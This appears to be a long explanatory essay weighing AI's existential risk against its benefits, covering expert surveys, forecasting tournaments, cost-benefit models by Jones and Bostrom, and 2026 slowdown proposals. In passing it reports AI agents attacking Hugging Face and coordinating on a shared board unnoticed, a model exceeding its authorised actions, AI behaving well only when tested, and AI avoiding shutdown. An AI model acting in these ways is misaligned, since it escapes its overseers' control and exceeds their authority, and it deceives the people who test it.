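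AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The respondents answered long before the mathematical results of 2026, so those results can't explain the increase.

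More of these researchers worried about other harms. Some 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These findings are compatible, because a researcher can think an AI catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about other harms.

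### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events a few months or years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with experts on AI, nuclear war and disease for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other.

In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at about 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the two groups' beliefs hardly converged during the tournament.

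It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The experts knew more about AI. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but only on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030.

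### What counts as a catastrophe

The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by that year if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. A headline about the risk of "AI disaster" could use any of these numbers. None of them covers a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

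*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005.

Wording affects forecast dates just as much. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they said 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should have been much closer. In the 2023 survey the gap was about 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

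People who run a survey can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability. It corrected this after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Eight weeks of argument

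After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether concerned and sceptical people would agree if they discussed AI for longer. It published the results as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024) and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, and the sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts.

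For eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote forecasts, and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many said the discussion wasn't why their estimates had changed. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

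The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers paired concerned participants with sceptics and calculated how much learning the answer would narrow each pair's disagreement, averaged over the possible answers. For the median pair, the 22.7-point gap would shrink by about 1.2 points.

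Progress in many AI capabilities would have done little to settle the disagreement. Both groups already expected AI to exceed people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with a median chance of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. So a proof of a famous theorem would probably not have changed many minds in either group. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The break-ins of July 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than the Riemann proof is, although they don't show that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

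The groups disagreed mainly about four things: how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included extinction and big falls in population or well-being.

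The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many of a continent's large animals often died out when humans arrived, and they trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader of the summary thought it was strong evidence against the concerned group's argument that the sceptics did not change their minds, because the superforecasters were chosen for good judgement. This is reasonable, but their judgement had been tested only on much shorter-term forecasts.

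### Estimates from individual researchers

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several researchers then published their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

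*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Because of those conditions, his estimate can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

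Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate." He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that nobody knows how. In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024), they argued that there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk and no accepted theory from which to derive it. Hinton thinks people should be cautious because the risk is unknown, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on made-up numbers.

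*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 241 language models to the general AI Impacts question was also 10.0%. The models learned from much of the same text, which includes people's estimates, so their answers aren't independent.

### How much the Riemann proof should change an estimate

A simple multiplication shows why a new AI ability may have little effect on someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will exceed people at planning and invention, a 20% chance that it will then have the wrong goals, and a 30% chance that this will then lead to catastrophe. Her estimate of the risk is

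0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

If the results of 2026 persuaded her to raise the first number to 95%, the risk would rise to 5.7%. Even certainty that AI will exceed people would raise the risk only to 6%, so most of her disagreement with other people must come from the other two numbers.

| | AI exceeds people | Wrong goals | Catastrophe follows | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
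| After the proof | 95% | 20% | 30% | 5.7% |
| A sceptic | 95% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| A pessimist | 95% | 80% | 80% | 61% |

The sceptic and the pessimist in the table agree completely about what AI will be able to do, but their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 640.

A jump from 50% to 95% is also generous, because it is justified only if the proof was 19 times as likely in a world where AI will exceed people at planning and invention as in a world where it won't. AI might be brilliant at mathematics, where it has a checker, and still be poor at running a company. If the proof is only three times as likely in the first world, she should go from 50% to 75%, and the risk rises to 4.5%.

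As a rough comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median risk estimates of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts these figures and thinks both scenarios equally likely should put the risk at 6%. If she becomes certain of rapid progress, she should raise her estimate to 10%, again less than double. The proof can't make her certain of that, because in the institute's rapid scenario AI also matches or surpasses the best people at physical tasks.

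### Problems with multiplying

The multiplication is correct only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It can also go wrong when one cause affects several steps. Suppose companies are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, there is a 5% chance that the AI has the wrong goals and then a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they are careless, the chances are 35% and 50%. The averages are 20% and about 30%, and multiplying them gives 6%. But the true chance is

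0.5 × (0.05 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.09, or 9%

assuming that AI does exceed people. The careless companies are responsible for nearly all of it.

Evidence about AI's ability can therefore affect the other numbers. The panel's optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which would make catastrophe more likely. But a more capable AI might also help researchers with alignment and make wrong goals less likely.

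Splitting an event into more steps can also lower its estimated probability. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky has used this example to warn about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to list too many stages, forget that someone who survives the early ones has probably become stronger, and overlook other ways to reach the same result.

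The same trick can also make survival look unlikely. According to another reader of the institute's summary, the concerned group began its case by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If five things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of survival. Someone else could list five things that have to go wrong, give each an 80% chance, and get a 33% chance of doom.

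### The forecasters' records

Many experts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Other people have expected too much of AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, 40 years later. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them.

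It is too early to judge a more recent forecast of fast progress. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published "AI 2027," a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. By November 2025, he thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. A year later, his group published an update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All," which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

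One group of forecasters with an unusually pessimistic view of AI made good predictions for 2025. They were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of them thought AI that outperforms people at every task would have more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

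Their success is a reason to take their next benchmark forecasts seriously, but it is little evidence about whether they are right about extinction. Benchmarks test only the first number in the multiplication, so someone could predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about what goals an AI will have.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe are also almost impossible to score, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to compare them and a safe decade may provide little evidence about which was better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in each decade and another gives 0.1%. Their forecasts imply a 90% and a 99.9% chance of a safe decade, so one safe decade favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. It would take about 22 safe decades for the evidence to favour the second forecast by ten to one.

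Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to score than forecasts of extinction. By 2050, people will know whether AI has caused an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. A good record of forecasting such events would be more relevant to judging extinction forecasts than a good record of forecasting benchmark results, though extinction could still depend on factors that play no part in smaller accidents.

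### Who answers, and who pays them

AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on where they publish, but the leading AI companies now publish less in those venues, so the surveys probably include too few of their staff. That could matter, because company researchers and academics may have different expectations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than company researchers were. Company researchers see new models first, but people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to take jobs at AI companies.

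People who reply to a survey may be unusually worried about AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in its 2023 survey by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress." Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which suggests that unusually worried respondents didn't produce the result. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, so their answers may not be well informed.

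Only about a tenth of the people invited replied to the 2024 survey, so the others' answers could have changed the result considerably. But about 760 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even if everyone who didn't reply thought the chance was zero, more than a few people in the field would still be worried.

Selection can greatly affect estimates gathered at a public event. Before a Harvard discussion of existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published interviews with 12 current and former AI company employees. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých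 AI laboratoří*.

Money may also influence the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the AI Impacts survey for how it framed its questions and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so her group has little reason to please any particular funder. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid for the "Roots of Disagreement" study, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. Their choices could have made the concerned group more worried than typical experts, but they don't explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little.

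AI companies have reasons both to emphasize the danger and to play it down. Warning that their product could end the world advertises how powerful it is, but may also bring regulation that costs them money. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the people Palisade interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

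Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies that strict rules could hurt, and LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative to language models. On the other side, Yudkowsky's institute depends on donations from people who think the danger is real. The superforecasters seem to have had the least to gain from any particular answer, and they gave some of the lowest estimates. But they also expected AI to take much longer than it did to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics.

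## How to weigh the benefits against the risk

A patient might accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation to cure her cancer, but not in one to straighten her nose. Similarly, what to do about AI depends not only on how dangerous it is, but also on how much good it would do and whose lives count.

### What the optimists expect

In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Marc Andreessen promised every child a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He also expected faster growth and higher wages, but the essay contains almost no figures.

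In "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei hoped to see fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five or ten. That would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. Because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, he thought another doubling, to 150, would be in line with the trend. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was economic growth of 20% a year, which would double incomes in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

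In a passage quoted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

All these figures apply only if AI's risks are managed successfully. Amodei later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his 2024 essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. Anyone who uses his figures to decide whether to build AI still has to multiply them by the chance of reaching that point.

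Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion, so each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths. If AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths as an extra 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk. If it could prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would equal about 0.08 points. The lower figure is more realistic for the early years, because new treatments need trials.

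### How much risk greater wealth is worth

Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. The results surprised him, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*.

A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose AI would immediately multiply everyone's consumption by ten, but with probability *p* it would kill everyone instead. Economists use a number called utility for how good a given level of consumption is for a person. If today's consumption is 1 and extinction has a utility of 0, the gamble is worth taking when

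(1 − *p*) × *u*(10) > *u*(1)

so the break-even risk is 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(10).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. Three common curves are

- *u*(*c*) = *k* + ln *c*, for a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility)
- *u*(*c*) = *k* − 1/*c*, for a risk aversion of 2
- *u*(*c*) = *k* − 1/(2*c*²), for a risk aversion of 3

The constant *k* sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones worked out its value from how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. All three curves have a slope of 1 at today's consumption, so *u*(1) must equal 6, which requires *k* to be 6, 7 and 6.5 respectively.

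The break-even risk is 1 − 6/*u*(10). With logarithmic utility, *u*(10) is 6 + ln 10, or about 8.303, so the break-even risk is 28%. With a risk aversion of 2, *u*(10) is 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the break-even risk is 13%. With a risk aversion of 3, *u*(10) is 6.5 − 0.005 = 6.495, and the break-even risk is 7.6%.

The table also shows what happens if consumption becomes unlimited, or if it rises tenfold and people live twice as long.

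| Risk aversion | Tenfold consumption | Unlimited consumption | Tenfold consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 64% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 54% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so enough wealth can justify any risk short of certain death. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much. Someone with ten times the income can buy a better house, for example, but can't eat ten times as much food. Utility therefore approaches a ceiling (7 with a risk aversion of 2, 6.5 with 3) only slightly above the average American's current level.

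Longer lives don't run into this ceiling, because someone who risks her life to live longer is exchanging years of life for more years, rather than for the nicer things that wealth buys. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units."

The gains also depend on how much a person already consumes. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average breaks even at a risk of about 26%, twice the figure for the average American, if her consumption also rises tenfold. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to take the gamble.

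### Jones's own results

In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and the entire risk of extinction comes at the moment people start using the AI. He also modeled consumption becoming unlimited immediately. In some versions, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

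| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI doesn't lengthen lives, most of these thresholds are lower than in the simplified version, because people would get richer even without AI. Jones prefers a risk aversion above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1) would justify almost any risk for unlimited wealth. If he is right, the economic case for taking large risks depends mainly on medicine. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%. With a risk aversion of 2, that is twice the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but about a third of the acceptable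 risk if AI also doubles their lifespans.

A small change in the risk can also reverse the answer. In another version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed chance of extinction for every year people use it. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if the risk is 1% a year. With logarithmic utility, people would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the risk is 2% a year, the ratio falls to 5, and they shouldn't start at all because a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption.

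Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, which his figures suggest would be worth a great deal. The $250,000 for a year of life comes from valuing a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption. Jones took up this question in "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?", a 2025 paper listed in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

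Tom Houlden added the option of a pause in *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. Some pauses are worthwhile in the corrected version that were not in the original. Models like these help identify which assumptions matter, but they are an unreliable basis for choosing a date.

### Whether people who don't exist yet count

Jones's calculation gives extinction a utility of zero for each person, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also prevent future generations from being born.

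Nick Bostrom made a famous argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The local group of galaxy clusters has about 10¹³ stars. If technology could one day support ten billion people around each star, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling the region would then prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could survive for a billion years, raising its chance of surviving by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Any realistic delay to AI would be far shorter, so on this view a small reduction in extinction risk would justify it.

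Even if space settlement turns out to be impossible, the number of future people could be very large. If people stayed on Earth for another million years and births continued at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, about 130 trillion people would be born. One per cent of that is more than 150 times the number of people alive now.

A deeper objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Anyone who agrees will care about extinction mainly because it would kill people who are already alive. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone with this person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age while they wait for the benefits.

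### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom weighed the benefits of superintelligence against the risk in his 2026 paper. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline the risk will die anyway.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with probability *x* of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

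(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of death, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. People may value their next 40 years more than a distant century, and they may be able to make the AI safer by waiting. He gives a formula for the best wait in years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

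Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch now, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the launch would carry a 50% risk today, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
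| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits come when research works at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little when research makes almost no difference, and people don't have to wait long when it works very quickly.

But the calculation overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year, while Bostrom implies 62 million deaths a year, which is about 0.76% of the population. Most people alive now are young enough that they are unlikely to die within the next few years. With the lower death rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, so the best wait is probably between the two.

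Bostrom's later versions also account for a preference for benefits that come sooner. This preference usually favors a longer wait if AI only makes lives longer, but can favor a shorter one if AI also makes them much better. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

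The best date also differs between people. An 85-year-old may have no chance of benefiting from AI that arrives in 20 years, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off strengthens the case for speed, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose.

Critics objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what people care about, such as what happens to their children and to humanity. One pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour a deal that killed 97% of people to give the other 3% enormously long lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but wanted to know what it implied because it might be part of a more plausible view. He says in the paper's preface that he had planned to examine the interests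 of future generations but left them for later work.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65, so he was one of the people whose interests Bostrom was trying to take into account.

Even people who want only to survive may disagree with society as a whole about how much risk to take. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept more. Better safety methods might then encourage such people to launch AGI sooner, leaving the overall risk no lower.

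### Objections to calculating the expected result

All these calculations multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and people often object that the probabilities are invented. Jones admits this about his 1% and 2%. A break-even risk helps a little, because someone using it only has to decide whether the actual risk is above or below, say, 13%, but experts' estimates fall on both sides of that number.

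Careful calculations by experts can also be wrong because they leave something out. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. They understood bombs much better than anyone understands superintelligence. This uncertainty is a reason to accept only risks well below any break-even level, but a government that refuses to use invented probabilities still has to allow AI development or restrict it.

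Another problem is that enormous stakes can outweigh everything else. If an action has one chance in a quadrillion of saving 10²³ future lives, its expected value is 100 million lives. By that reasoning, it would be better than saving ten million people from a famine for certain. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

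This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on tiny probabilities and vast futures, but it isn't a good reply to most warnings about AI. A 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, and the deaths of 8.2 billion living people would matter even if nobody came after them. It is also a problem for optimists, because someone who expects AI to bring unlimited wealth or lives of 1,400 years can justify nearly any danger in the same way.

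Irreversible decisions need separate treatment because waiting may bring information. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that consumption would rise tenfold. With a risk aversion of 2, launching now gives 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.21, compared with 6 for never launching. But if researchers could find out first, they would launch only if the AI was safe, and the average would be (6.9 + 6)/2 = 6.45. Even if finding out took five of the next forty years, the average would be about 6.39. So a person who would accept the gamble today should still prefer to wait, as long as waiting reveals whether the AI is safe. It may reveal very little if the AI can recognise tests and behave well during them.

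Not launching can also become irreversible. People who die during a pause cannot be brought back, and Bostrom worries that governments might keep extending a temporary ban until it becomes permanent.

The comparison with surgery fails most clearly on consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, and those who refuse can't opt out. In a 2025 survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. People who want to build it quickly can answer that patients with incurable diseases haven't consented to a delay. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to cure her, and AI companies would be imposing a new danger on people who may want nothing from them.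 So even if the break-even risk is calculated correctly, it is a poor guide to what a company may do without permission.

### Proposals to slow down

There are options between launching superintelligence tomorrow and banning it forever. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter that called for preparations to slow development in case that became necessary. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became much more alarmed after the letter, when they learned that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board. OpenAI noticed this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

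Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer. He still thought companies had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

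Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* describes Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards, and governments would then seek wider international cooperation. He didn't ask companies to stop training models. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he also suggested a "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself.

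Counting lives gives a rough test of this proposal. Even if AI would have prevented every death from the first day, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.4%. If AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% should reject the delay if AI would have prevented every death, because the delay could not reduce the risk by 1.5 points. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should probably accept the delay, unless slowing down creates other dangers.

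The most serious of these is that a less careful rival might take the lead. Suppose a careful company could launch now with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or wait a year and reduce the risk to 4%. Its rival would launch with a 15% risk. If the wait gives the rival a 5% chance of getting there first, the total risk is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 15% = 4.55%

and waiting is safer. If the chance is 20%, the total is 6.2%, and waiting makes things worse. The break-even chance is about 9%. This is why Amodei wants companies and countries to slow down together, and why Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up part of its lead on safety, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

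Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but said a handful of companies must not control the technology, and that David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

Others doubted that anyone could slow AI. Das (2026) quotes two of them in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, expected business pressure and competition from China to prevent a slowdown. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, said that people who think they can control the speed of technology are "just deluding themselves." Money is certainly an obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new ability helps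 justify a higher price, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to who was proposing to manage it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all companies equally preserves the leader's position. That is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set the pace, though it doesn't reduce the danger.

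### What companies and governments did

Companies have slowed down somewhat. OpenAI paused training for just over two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users. It also matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Reuters reported on 28 September, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", that the company had dropped its planned public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Dropping a release loses a company money, so it is better evidence of caution than a promise is.

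Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. If each government believes the other will go ahead, neither has much reason to stop.

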